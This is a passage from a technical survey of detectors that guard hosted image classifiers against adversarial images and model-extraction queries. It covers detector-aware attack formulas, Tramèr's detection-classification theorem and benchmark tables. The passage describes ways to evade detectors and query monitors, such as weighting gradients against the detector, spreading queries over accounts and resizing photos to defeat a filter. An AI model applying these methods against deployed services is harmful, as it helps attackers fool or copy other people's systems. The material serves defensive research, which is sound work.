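| SimBA | 0.63 | 27% | 4% |
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 63% | 89% |

People found SimBA's images easy to spot and SimBA-DCT's hard, but the detector caught more of the SimBA-DCT images than of the SimBA images. A human reviewer and a detector can therefore each catch some of the images the other misses. Ordinary compression also weakened most images from every attack except ECLIPSE.

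The first two columns of figures describe different images. The survey limited changes to 0.05, half the limit in the detector test, so the changes in the ECLIPSE images that escaped the detector were probably more visible than those in the images people rated. The participants were mostly students under 30, and those who had never heard of adversarial images gave higher ratings to everything, including unaltered pictures, so human reviewers raise false alarms too.

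ECLIPSE is least stealthy against a query monitor. It needed a median of 8,125 queries per picture, roughly as many as SimBA in the same experiment and more than Square Attack or SimBA-DCT. At Google's 2019 price, those queries would cost about $12, which is no great obstacle, but query-history monitoring is designed to detect thousands of near-copies of one cat picture from a single account. Panebianco and colleagues accept that an attacker would need several accounts and a way to spread the requests among them. The attack also needs the classifier's scores, so it does not work against a service that returns only a label.

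## Whether a detector can be trained to withstand attacks aimed at it

Most of the detectors described so far learned only from attacks on the target classifier. An attacker who also takes the detector into account can send images unlike any the detector was trained on. Defenders can respond by generating detector-aware attacks during training, so that the detector learns from those too.

These attacks depend on the detector's weights, so they go out of date as the detector trains on them. The defender therefore has to keep generating new ones. Each time, the defender searches for a change to the image, no larger than ε, that fools both the classifier and the current detector, then adjusts the detector's weights so that it recognises the changed image. Researchers call this adversarial training, and had already used it to make classifiers harder to fool. Below, a "hardened" detector or classifier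 is one trained this way.

### Training against a moving attack

Metzen and colleagues tried this in the same 2017 paper that introduced their detector. Their detector-aware attack extends the iterated gradient-sign attack. Let J_cls be the classifier's cost for the correct label and J_det the detector's cost for the label "attack". Raising J_cls pushes the picture towards a wrong label, and raising J_det makes it look more ordinary to the detector. Each step is

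xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det) ] }

The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector. Where the two signs agree, the pixel value moves by the full α. Where they disagree, it moves by α(1 − 2σ) in the direction that fools the classifier. With α = 0.25, as in the paper, and σ = 0.3, that is a move of 0.1. If σ is above 0.5, the pixel value moves in the direction that fools the detector instead.

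Metzen and colleagues made new attack images for every small batch of pictures during training, altering each picture with probability one half and drawing σ at random each time. They saw a risk that training would cycle, with the detector losing its ability to detect old attacks as it adapted to new ones. In practice, training stabilized without careful tuning.

They tested on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 1 on the 0–255 scale. They counted only attack images that fooled the classifier, because an attack with σ near 1 can evade the detector by leaving the image unchanged. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the ordinary detector's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. The hardened detector's accuracy stayed above 70% at all 11 values of σ.

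An accuracy of 70% is an improvement, but it is still weak protection. On a test set split evenly between attacks and legitimate queries, it could mean catching 60% of attacks while wrongly flagging 20% of legitimate queries. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training.

Metzen and colleagues suggested that the improvement may arise because fewer images fool both networks, or because the ones that do are scattered so irregularly that a gradient-based attack has trouble finding them. If the second reason is the main one, a better search could undo the gain. Carlini and Wagner evaded a detector of this design that they had trained in the ordinary way, but they reported no attack on the hardened version.

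### One detector for each class

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019), in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*, trained a separate detector for each class. An attack that makes the target classifier answer "cat" uses a picture of something else, so the "cat" detector only has to tell real cats from altered pictures of other things. The provider runs the classifier first, then the detector for the class it returns.

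To train the cat detector h, they used unaltered cats together with pictures from the other classes, each altered to pass as a cat:

cost = average over cats of L(h(x), 1) + average over other pictures of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(h(x + δ), 0) ]

L is the loss for a wrong answer, where the label is 1 for an ordinary cat image and 0 for an attack. The attack used in training is optimized to fool only the detector, not the target classifier. Training therefore prepares the detector for every image within ε that could fool both networks, and for many that would fool only the detector.

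On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 out of 255, the first two detectors had AUCs of 0.92 and 0.96 against a 40-step attack like the one used in training. A 500-step attack lowered each AUC by about 0.005 or less. A detector for dogs, on a regrouped subset of ImageNet, scored 0.97 for changes of about 5 out of 255. A classifier with 1,000 classes would need 1,000 detectors, and Yin and colleagues name the computation required as a major drawback. They checked only the dog detector on ImageNet because their computing resources were limited.

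They also compared the whole system with dropout, the most resistant scheme in Carlini and Wagner's study. With a false positive rate of 5%, an attacker who wanted every image to pass had to alter CIFAR-10 images by an average L2 distance of 1.5, compared with 1.1 for dropout. On MNIST the distances were 5.65 and 3.68.

The detectors can also replace the target classifier. The provider runs all ten, picks the class whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if even that score is low. Images that fooled this version often had visible features of the wrong class, which suggests that the detectors had learned something about what each class looks like.

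An independent retest soon followed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes the original tests as well designed, and its researchers at first expected the defence to hold. They measured robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that an attack cannot turn into an unflagged wrong answer. Both sets of figures are for CIFAR-10, changes of up to 8 out of 255 and a false positive rate of 5%:

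| System | Robust accuracy, original attack | Robust accuracy, retest |
|---|---|---|
| Target classifier with ten detectors | 30% | 11% |
| Ten detectors acting as the classifier | 55% | 37% |

For comparison, Yin and colleagues measured 47% for a hardened classifier with no detector, with changes of the same size. A provider would have been better protected by hardening the classifier directly. Still, both systems stayed above zero, unlike the 2017 detectors. Longer attacks with more random restarts lowered the result by only about one more point, so the retest is probably close to what the best attack could achieve.

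### Newer detectors, from near-perfect to modest

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, reported much better results with a method called RADAR. Their detectors were six standard image networks, first trained on plain PGD attacks. They then trained each detector further on an even mix of ordinary pictures and attack images from orthogonal projected gradient descent, the attack with which Bryniarski and colleagues had evaded four detectors. This attack avoids undoing its progress against one network while it works on the other. Changes could be as large as 16 out of 255. The averages over the six detectors, with success rates measured at a false positive rate of 5%, were:

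| Data set | AUC before hardening | AUC after | Attacks that succeeded before | Attacks that succeeded after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.13 | 0.98 | 84% | 1% |
| SVHN | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |
| 50 ImageNet classes | 0.00 | 0.99 | 98% | 0% |

Before hardening, every detector had an AUC of 1.00 against plain PGD, but most rated nearly every image from the detector-aware attack as less suspicious than ordinary images. Hardening reversed this ranking, and the detectors still caught plain PGD almost perfectly.

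Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, had a different aim. When a provider replaces its target classifier, a detector that reads the old one's inner layers stops working. GraphRectify keeps the trained core of the detector and learns a small adapter that translates the new classifier's activity into the form the core expects. In October 2026 they tested it with four detector-aware attacks at 8 out of 255, on CIFAR-10, SVHN and STL-10:

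| Detector-aware attack | Steps | AUC of GraphRectify | AUC of a detector trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient sign | 1 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
| PGD | 20 | 0.874 | 0.810 |
| C&W-style | 40 | 0.885 | 0.835 |
| PGD with adaptive step size | 100 | 0.912 | 0.877 |

Overall, GraphRectify had an AUC of 0.877 and an accuracy of 70.8%. If the scores of normal and attack images followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch about half of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. GraphRectify was not trained to withstand attacks aimed at it, since its training attacks targeted only the image classifier.

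Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), whose vision-language study also included a detector-aware test, published a hardened detector in November 2026 in *Learning to Verify*. They copy the target classifier and train the copy, called a verifier, to give the correct label even on images built to fool both networks. In use, the classifier predicts a class and the verifier assigns that class a probability. The provider rejects the image if the probability is unusually low for that class.

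They trained the verifier with seven-step attacks and tested it with 80-step ones, both limited to 8 out of 255. They also ran a C&W-style attack with an L2 limit of 3.0, a type absent from the training:

| Data set | Attack | AUC | Caught at 5% false positives | Passed the detector in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.79 | 39% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | C&W-style, L2 | 0.65 | 3% | 96% |
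| SVHN | PGD | 0.81 | 42% | 57% |
| SVHN | C&W-style, L2 | 0.72 | 2% | 95% |
| STL-10 | PGD | 0.80 | 47% | 51% |
| STL-10 | C&W-style, L2 | 0.88 | 62% | 38% |

The last column uses a separate threshold for each class, so the last two columns do not add up to 100%. Every attack image in the test had already made the classifier output a label that the attacker chose. A fully informed attacker therefore got more than half of these images past a detector trained for this situation.

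The failure against L2 attacks is partly due to their size. On a CIFAR-10 picture, changing every pixel value by 8 steps gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, so the limit of 3.0 allowed a larger change. STL-10 pictures have nine times as many pixels at full size. If Vashagh and Razavi-Far used them at that size, the same limit allowed less than 5 steps per value, which may explain why the verifier did better on them.

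### Whether the test attacks were strong enough

The share of attacks that succeeded in these results ranges from almost none to more than half, and much of the difference may come from the attacks used. RADAR was tested only against the attack it was trained on and a similar one from the same paper. These attacks also changed the images twice as much as those in the other recent tests. When Lapid and colleagues tried smaller changes, detection generally weakened, and up to 17% of attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

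Lapid and colleagues also plotted the attack's progress. It reached its goal within a few steps before hardening, but stalled early and far from the goal afterwards. They take this as a sign of resilience, and it may be. However, gradient masking can also make an attack stall, because the gradients stop giving useful directions even though fooling images still exist nearby. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help distinguish between these explanations.

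In the GraphRectify figures, the detector had its lowest AUC on the one-step attack, even though a 100-step attack should find images at least as hard to detect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* treats a one-step attack that succeeds where longer ones fail as a possible sign of gradient masking. A more innocent explanation is that the AUC may include one-step images that never fooled the classifier and so were less disturbed.

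A comparison with RADAR makes it more likely that the attacks used to test GraphRectify were weak. Before hardening, RADAR's detectors, like GraphRectify, had been trained only on attacks against the classifier. Their AUCs against detector-aware attacks were mostly close to zero, whereas GraphRectify scored 0.877. GraphRectify's test attacks gave the classifier and the detector fixed, equal weight, and Metzen and colleagues had found that results depend heavily on this weighting. Vashagh and Razavi-Far themselves call for stronger detector-aware tests.

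The verifier's results are more believable because they are less impressive. On CIFAR-10, three attacks limited to perturbations of 8/255 gave AUCs within 0.002 of one another, even though two of the attacks were not used in training. But all three follow gradients in much the same way, so the similar AUCs are limited evidence that no better attack exists.

A determined attacker would try several methods, tune them to the detector and keep whichever worked. Only Yin and colleagues' detectors have faced a test from outsiders that was demanding by this standard, and in that test the robust accuracy of one version fell by almost two thirds.

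### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

The verifier detects attacks by classifying altered images correctly, and Yin and colleagues' detectors can serve as a classifier. Both reflect a general link between detection and classification. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier, although a very slow one.

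The theorem treats the target classifier and the detector as one system with a reject option. For each image, the system D gives either a label or the answer "reject". Let d(x, x̂) be the distance between two images. D is robust on a picture x with correct label y, up to distance ε, if two conditions hold:

1. D(x) = y, so the system labels the unaltered picture correctly and does not reject it.
2. For every image x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, D(x̂) is either y or "reject".

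The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. A classifier without a reject option has to meet a stricter requirement, which is to give the label y to every image within the distance.

Suppose D is robust on x up to ε. Tramèr builds a classifier C that handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

1. Run D on x̂. If D gives a label, return it.
2. If D rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that D does not reject, and return its label.
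3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

C is then robust on x up to ε/2. To see why, let an attacker alter x into some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε/2. If D gives x̂ a label, that label must be y, because x̂ lies within ε of x. If D rejects x̂, the search in step 2 is certain to find something, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and D does not reject x. The search might find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far away it can be:

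d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

D must therefore label x′ as y or reject it. The search returns only images that D does not reject, so D labels x′ as y. This holds for every image on which D is robust, so C's robust accuracy at ε/2 is at least as high as D's at ε.

A toy case with one-pixel pictures, where a cat has the value 100 and a dog 110, shows where the factor of two comes from. D answers "cat" from 99 to 101 and "dog" from 109 to 111, and rejects everything else. D is robust up to ε = 8, because a cat moved to 108 is still rejected. If an attacker moves the cat to 104, the search covers 100 to 108 and finds only values that D labels "cat". If the attacker moves it to 105, the search covers 101 to 109 and finds values with both labels, so the guarantee no longer holds.

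Error-correcting codes have the same property, in that a code that detects a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 000 and 1 as 111. If noise flips one or two digits, the receiver sees a mixed group and knows that something went wrong. The receiver can correct only one flipped digit, by choosing the nearer of 000 and 111, because two flips bring 000 closer to 111. In Tramèr's construction, the unaltered picture corresponds to the transmitted digits, the attack to the noise, and the search in step 2 to the correction.

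Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 gives a slow detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an image whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepted x̂, a version of image x altered by at most ε, with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong label, including the point halfway between x and x̂. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this cannot happen. Unlike the first construction, this detector may reject every unaltered image on which the classifier is not robust.

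### Using the theorem to check published results

The theorem lets a reader compare claims about detectors with the better-tested results on classifiers. Suppose a paper reports that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. In 2022, the best classifier trained without extra images reached about 79% at 4/255. The detector claim therefore deserves as much doubt as a claim to have raised classifier accuracy from 79% to 90%.

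The implied classifier is far too slow to use, since step 2 would have to search a space with 3,072 dimensions for every rejected image. Tramèr argues that even a slow robust classifier would be surprising because, as far as anyone knew, more computing did not make classifiers more robust. Hardened classifiers could already reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training pictures but failed on new ones, which suggests that they lacked data rather than computing. The construction needs no new data, and it uses its extra computing only when answering a query. This argument is evidence rather than proof, and it rests on what researchers knew in 2022.

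Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. Few papers reported robust accuracy directly, so for most he used a cautious lower limit:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error)

One detector, presented at ICML in 2021, flagged 20% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images and missed 19% of attacks with an L2 distance of up to 4. Combined with the classifier's own 5% error, these rates imply a robust accuracy of at least 56%, while the best classifier at a distance of 2 had a robust accuracy of 10%. On MNIST, the same paper used a limit of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could replace a 3 with a real 8, so no detector could do well against the strongest attack of that size.

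The results reported for 12 of the 14 detectors, including the 2017 detector of Grosse and colleagues and the one-per-class detectors of Yin and colleagues, implied a classifier far more robust than any known. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks. Tramèr read their results as estimates of worst-case performance, which some of the tests were not meant to measure. A detector can catch 98% of gradient-sign images without contradicting the theorem.

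Passing the check doesn't prove that a detector is robust either. One of the two detectors that passed was the ICML 2019 scheme that adds noise and monitors the logits. Hosseini and colleagues cut its true positive rate to 2.2%.

The hardened detectors can go through the same check. The figures below are for CIFAR-10. The robust accuracies in the last two rows come from applying Tramèr's reasoning to the published numbers:

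| Detector | Largest change | Robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier in 2022 at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, ten detectors as classifier, after the retest | 8/255 | 37% | 79% |
| Verifier of Vashagh and Razavi-Far | 8/255 | About 35–40% | 79% |
| RADAR, VGG-16 version | 16/255 | 89% | Between 59% and 79% |

The verifier's figure assumes that an attacker can force a wrong label on nearly every picture, as is usual when an ordinary classifier faces perturbations of this size. RADAR's figure follows from 6% ordinary error, 5% false positives and no successful attacks. It would imply a classifier with 89% robust accuracy at 8/255, well above the best classifier of 2022. More likely, stronger attacks would get past RADAR.

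The other two detectors perform far below what the theorem allows. By the reverse construction, a classifier with 79% robust accuracy at 4/255 already gives a detector with about 79% at 8/255, but that detector is slow. The open problem is to build a better hardened detector that is also fast.

Certified defences come closest to doing so. These are systems for which a mathematical proof, instead of a trial attack, shows that no change within the limit can succeed on a given picture. Tramèr compared a certified classifier with a certified detector on CIFAR-10:

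| Classifier's limit | Certified robust accuracy | Detector's limit | Certified robust accuracy with detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 39% | 8/255 | 37% |
| 8/255 | 33% | 16/255 | 32% |

The detector is fast enough to run, and it matches the classifier to within two points at twice the distance. A provider can therefore guarantee, for only about a third of pictures, that no attack within 8/255 will defeat the detector, however much the attacker knows.

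### Attackers outside the theorem

Under the theorem, a picture counts as a failure if any image within ε of it gets past the system with a wrong label, whether or not an attacker can find that image. An attacker who sees only labels and refusals, or who can make only a few hundred queries, may never find it. A detector with poor robust accuracy can still stop most such attackers, and the proof does not rule this out.

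The theorem also does not account for computing time in either direction, so it does not rule out a fast robust detector even if every equally robust classifier is slow. The proof works only for measures of distance that obey the triangle inequality, so it does not cover adversarial patches, in which the attacker replaces a small area of the picture with anything. Researchers usually measure a patch by the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, and that measure does not obey the inequality.

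For a hosted service, the practical value of hardening depends as much on how the detector handles weaker attackers as on how it handles the strongest. Hardening did not make the detectors worse at catching attackers who were unaware of them. RADAR kept an average AUC of at least 0.98 against plain PGD, and on MNIST the detectors of Yin and colleagues caught every image from an attack that targeted only the classifier.

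Lapid and colleagues give a further reason to harden the detector and leave the classifier as it is. A hardened classifier makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and they argue that their approach removes this trade-off. However, a detector can also raise false alarms on ordinary pictures. The verifier's target classifier labels 93.0% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, and the verifier flags 5.6% of all ordinary pictures. At worst, about 87% of customers' pictures get a correct answer without a flag, the same share that the hardened classifier in Yin and colleagues' comparison labels correctly. But the provider can choose what to do with a flagged picture, such as sending it to a person, whereas a hardened classifier would just return a wrong label.

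## Whether a detector catches queries meant to copy the model

An extraction query needs no alteration and no wrong label, only an answer that helps to train the copy. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats copying as a form of active learning, in which a learning program chooses the examples it wants someone to label. Here the target classifier does the labelling. One common strategy is to choose images on which the classifier is unsure, as measured by the entropy of its scores p₁ to p_N:

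H = −Σ pᵢ · log₂ pᵢ

If a picture scores 97% for "cat", 2% for "dog" and 1% for "fox", the entropy H is 0.22 bits. If the scores are 40%, 35% and 25%, H is 1.56 bits, and the attacker learns more from the answer about where the boundaries between the classes lie. Honest customers also send pictures that produce high entropy, so high entropy is weak evidence of an attack.

Missing a single query matters much less when the attacker is copying the model than in evasion, where one undetected image may be enough. If a detector catches 90% of an attacker's 100,000 queries and the provider withholds those answers, the attacker still gets 10,000 answers. Getting all 100,000 would take a million queries, which would cost $1,500 at Google's 2019 price. Detection therefore makes copying more expensive, by an amount that depends on the share of queries it misses.

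### Where extraction queries come from

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAME*, sort extraction queries into three groups by the source of the images:

| Source | Typical attack | What might give the query away |
|---|---|---|
| Public images | Knockoff nets | An unusual subject for this service |
| Slightly altered images | Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), CloudLeak | The alteration |
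| Synthetic images | Data-free model extraction (DFME) | Traces left by the image generator |

JBDA starts from a small number of real images, 200 in Xie and colleagues' tests. The attacker has the target classifier label them, trains a first copy, and uses the copy's gradients to alter the images. The target classifier then labels the altered images, and the attacker trains the copy again. These queries resemble adversarial images, but the attacker uses them to map the class boundaries.

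Copies made this way tend to be much less accurate than copies made by other methods, according to *D-ADD* (2025). In *RADEP*, Chakraborty, Ahamed and colleagues (2025) found the same for JBDA but not for CloudLeak, which starts from a network already trained to recognise images. On an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier that returned scores, the copies reached 44% accuracy with a version of JBDA, 73% with public images and 80% with CloudLeak.

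An attacker with no suitable pictures can generate them. DFME trains a generator network alongside the copy, so the first images are noise and the attack needs a very large number of queries. Diffusion models produce realistic pictures from the start, so attacks that use them need far fewer. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, report making better copies than earlier methods did with one hundredth of the queries.

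Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and divided real images into finer categories. An attacker copying a bird classifier, for example, might use part of the owner's own collection, bird photographs from elsewhere, or pictures of unrelated things. They suggest that using bird photographs from elsewhere may be the most realistic case, and found that researchers had studied it least. The evidence is also narrow because 38 of the 47 papers used CIFAR-10.

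### A filter that learns what customers send

To detect Knockoff queries, Atli and colleagues took ResNet-101, a network already trained on ImageNet, froze its weights, and replaced its last layer with logistic regression, a simple two-way classifier. They trained that layer to separate the owner's training images from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. Because the rest of the network doesn't change, the provider can compute each image's features once and then train the last layer in minutes on an ordinary processor.

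The detector uses a frozen ResNet-101, chosen after comparing eight networks on the bird classifier. It caught 93% of attack queries and passed 93% of ordinary images. A smaller network trained from scratch caught 95% of attack queries but passed only 82% of ordinary images, and a deeper frozen network did no better than the ResNet-101.

The main test used 10,000 ImageNet photographs that the filter had not seen as attack queries, and the owner's test pictures as ordinary images. In a separate experiment, Atli and colleagues assumed that the filter caught every attack query and that the provider answered each with the correct scores shuffled among the classes. The attacker, unaware of this, trained a copy on the shuffled answers.

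| Target classifier | Attack queries flagged | Ordinary images passed | Copy's accuracy, true answers | Copy's accuracy, shuffled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 94.8% | 18.8% |
| Retina scans | 99% | 99% | 53.5% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96% | 96% | 88.2% | 2.9% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 70.9% | 20.1% |
| Caltech (256 kinds of object) | 63% | 56% | 72.7% | 29.6% |

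The pattern follows how much the attacker's pictures overlap with the owner's. ImageNet shares no classes with the traffic signs or the retina scans, and few of its photographs look like them. It does contain birds, as well as animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Caltech contains everyday objects, and 42% of its class names also appear in ImageNet. The Caltech filter would flag 44% of ordinary images, so no provider could use it.

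Part of the Caltech failure may come from the training method. Atli and colleagues left out from training the owner's pictures whose classes also appear in ImageNet. If the test set still contained those classes, the filter was classifying ordinary images of kinds it had not been trained on.

When the attacker used 20,000 photographs from OpenImages, another public collection, the results were the same for four of the classifiers and within three points for Caltech. The filter had therefore learned something more general than what ImageNet photographs look like, although both collections contain everyday photographs.

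Atli and colleagues also tested three methods that detect unfamiliar images from the target classifier's scores or internal activations. With thresholds set to pass the same share of ordinary images as the trained filter, the best of the three caught 54% of attack queries on birds and 89% on CIFAR-10, less than the filter caught on either. On Caltech, two of them caught more than the filter, at 87% and 88%. But at a more reasonable false positive rate of 5%, none of the three caught more than 13% of the Caltech queries.

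The CIFAR-10 result may overstate how well the filter works, because the filter could have learned to recognise image quality. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 by 32 pixels, and Atli and colleagues enlarged them to 224 by 224, which makes them blurry. ImageNet photographs are sharp at that size. If the filter relied partly on blur, an attacker could get past it by shrinking each photograph and enlarging it again before sending it. Atli and colleagues enlarged the traffic sign pictures in the same way.

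Shuffling the answers greatly reduced the copies' accuracy, but the copies still learned from them. With 256 classes, a copy trained on randomly shuffled scores should be right about 0.4% of the time, yet the Caltech copy reached 29.6%. The CIFAR-10 copy was right only 2.9% of the time, far below the 10% expected from guessing, so it had learned to avoid the right label. The shuffling was probably not fully random. In deployment, the filter would also miss some queries, over a third of them on Caltech, and the attacker would get unshuffled answers to those.

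### When the attacker's pictures look like a customer's

Atli and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows what the service does can collect pictures of the right kind. Suppose that a share m of the attacker's queries come from the same distribution as customers' pictures. The detector flags these at its false positive rate f and flags the rest at its usual true positive rate t, so overall it flags

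m · f + (1 − m) · t

For the bird filter, t is 93% and f is 7%, so it flags 50% of the attacker's queries if half of them look like customers' pictures, and 7% if all of them do. In the second case, the true positive rate equals the false positive rate at every threshold, so the AUC is 0.5 and more training cannot help. Queries in an evasion attack cannot resemble customers' pictures this closely, because the attacker has to change a particular picture enough to alter its label.

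Attackers also tend to get better copies when their pictures resemble those customers send. When Atli and colleagues queried the other four classifiers with retina scans, the copies reached only 3.9% to 41.9% accuracy. In their CIFAR-10 attack, the classifier labeled few of the ImageNet photographs "deer" or "horse", and the copy was weakest on those classes. An attacker who added more pictures of deer and horses would fix that weakness and attract less suspicion.

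Suitable pictures are sometimes hard for attackers to find, especially for specialised medical or industrial tasks, which are also the tasks on which the filter worked best. This advantage for defenders may not last, because search engines and data vendors can supply pictures from most fields. The retina scans in Atli and colleagues' experiment came from Kaggle, a public site for data sets and competitions. Atli and colleagues concluded that a strong but realistic attacker would be virtually undetectable. *T2S* (2026) still lists the difficulty of identifying malicious users' queries as a limit on defences that depend on doing so.

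*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) considers defences that look for copying in the distribution of a client's queries. Such a defence should stop everyone who is copying the model and leave honest clients free to use it. The paper proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient defence of this kind can do both for models that a reasonably small decision tree can compute. The proof constructs attacks whose queries get past any such defence. The result does not cover neural networks that classify photographs.

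### Reconstructing the image

A detector can tell two collections of images apart even when they show the same things. In one of Xie and colleagues' tests, the target classifier recognised MNIST digits and the attacker sent handwritten digits from another collection. Detectors distinguished the two sets of digits fairly well.

Xie and colleagues wanted a detector that needs no examples of suspicious images. Their method, SAME, uses a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to restore an image after part of it has been hidden. They trained it only on the owner's images, so it restores unfamiliar ones badly. That does not help with slightly altered versions of the owner's images, so SAME also trains an auxiliary classifier to give the target classifier's answers from restored images. For an image x and its restored version x̂, the suspicion score is

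S(x) = a · ‖x − x̂‖² + (1 − a) · ‖F(x) − G(x̂)‖²

Here F is the target classifier, G is the auxiliary classifier, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large for unfamiliar images. The second is large when the two classifiers disagree, as they often do when someone has altered the image.

The trained alternative was outlier exposure, which builds the detector into the target classifier. The owner trains the classifier to label its usual images and also to spread its scores evenly across all classes for outlier images. An image is then suspicious if its scores are spread across many classes. The outliers were Japanese characters for MNIST and small ImageNet pictures for CIFAR-10. Against CIFAR-10, the attacker used public images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

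| Target classifier | Kind of query | AUC, outlier exposure | AUC, SAME | Ordinary images SAME flags when it catches 95% of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Altered (JBDA) | 0.59 | 0.93 | 27% |
| MNIST | Public (Knockoff) | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1% |
| MNIST | Synthetic (DFME) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered (JBDA) | 0.75 | 0.81 | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | Public (Knockoff) | 0.77 | 0.84 | 44% |
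| CIFAR-10 | Synthetic (DFME) | 0.74 | 0.98 | 13% |

These results are for the smaller of two query budgets, 1,000 on MNIST and 6,000 on CIFAR-10, and they changed little with the larger budgets. The text of *SAME* gives an AUC of 0.93 for public images on CIFAR-10, but its table gives 0.84.

SAME did at least as well as outlier exposure on every kind of query, but its lead is limited evidence about trained detectors in general. Outlier exposure was trained without altered images, so its AUC of 0.59 on them is unsurprising. JBDA images are made with gradient steps, much like the attacks that the 2017 detectors were trained to recognise, so a detector trained on JBDA images might do far better. The comparison does show that a provider cannot expect a detector trained on one source of queries to catch the others.

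The CIFAR-10 results for public images also fit the suspicion that Atli and colleagues' filter had an easy test. CIFAR-100 pictures have the same size and style as CIFAR-10 pictures, so blur doesn't help separate them. Outlier exposure reached an AUC of only 0.77, and it would flag 61% of ordinary images to catch 95% of these queries. Outlier exposure is a different kind of detector from the filter, so the two results are not directly comparable.

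### Uncertainty as a warning sign

Chakraborty and colleagues' RADEP scores each query by how unsure the target classifier is. The score combines the highest class score, the entropy, the gap between the top two classes, and how much the answer varies when the classifier runs with some randomness. RADEP also watches for unusual query rates, and the published accuracies do not separate the two parts. The tests covered altered and public images, but no images from a generator:

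| Target classifier | Attacker's public images | Accuracy, public images | Accuracy, JBDA | Accuracy, CloudLeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 95.9% | 90.6% | 87.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Handwritten digits | 72.5% | 83.7% | 76.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.9% | 81.9% | 80.3% |
| ImageNette (part of ImageNet) | ImageNet | 84.6% | 83.4% | 86.1% |

In the first two rows, RADEP was far better at detecting clothes sent to a digit classifier than digits sent to a clothing classifier, although a person would find both equally obvious. A classifier can be confident about a picture that belongs to none of its classes, so a detector that relies on the classifier's uncertainty can miss it. A filter trained on the owner's images would probably detect both cases easily.

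Chakraborty and colleagues do not report false positive rates or how many of the test queries were attacks, so the share of honest customers that RADEP would disturb is unknown. They report how accurate the copies were, which matters more to an owner. RADEP distorts its answers more as suspicion rises, and it also hardens the target classifier. Against an attack using public images on CIFAR-10, it cut the copy's accuracy from 69.4% to 47.1% when the service returned only labels, but just from 73.0% to 68.6% when the service returned scores. A detector that is right nearly 89% of the time can therefore leave the attacker with almost as good a copy as before if the provider responds too mildly to suspicious queries.

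### Synthetic queries

*Model-Guardian* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a detector only for synthetic images. Image generators enlarge small internal patterns into full pictures, which leaves faint artefacts that photographs lack. Model-Guardian brings these out by passing each image through a network already trained to tell generated pictures from real ones, then computing how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. The resulting gradient map keeps the artefacts and drops most of the picture's content.

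Three classifiers examine the map, and Model-Guardian flags the image if any one of them does. Each trained on 20,000 real and 20,000 synthetic images. The synthetic ones came from DFME for the first classifier, an older kind of image generator for the second, and a diffusion model for the third. Yang, Chen and colleagues then tested seven attacks that use no real images as queries, of which only DFME had appeared in training:

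| Attack | Flagged, using the raw image | Flagged, using the gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| DFME (in training) | 97.4% | 98.4% |
| MAZE | 79.2% | 97.2% |
| DisGUIDE | 76.3% | 96.4% |
| Dual Student | 72.0% | 95.6% |
| DaST | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| DFMS | 61.1% | 93.8% |
| QUDA | 56.9% | 91.7% |
| Average false positive rate | 8.0% | 4.1% |

The gradient map made almost no difference for DFME but added 18 to 35 points for the other attacks. This is good evidence that the choice of input can help a trained detector recognise attacks it was not trained on. It is also the strongest result for detecting single extraction queries from unfamiliar attacks, though only for synthetic images. Knockoff queries lack the artefacts of synthetic images, and an honest customer who sends an AI-generated picture may set off the detector.

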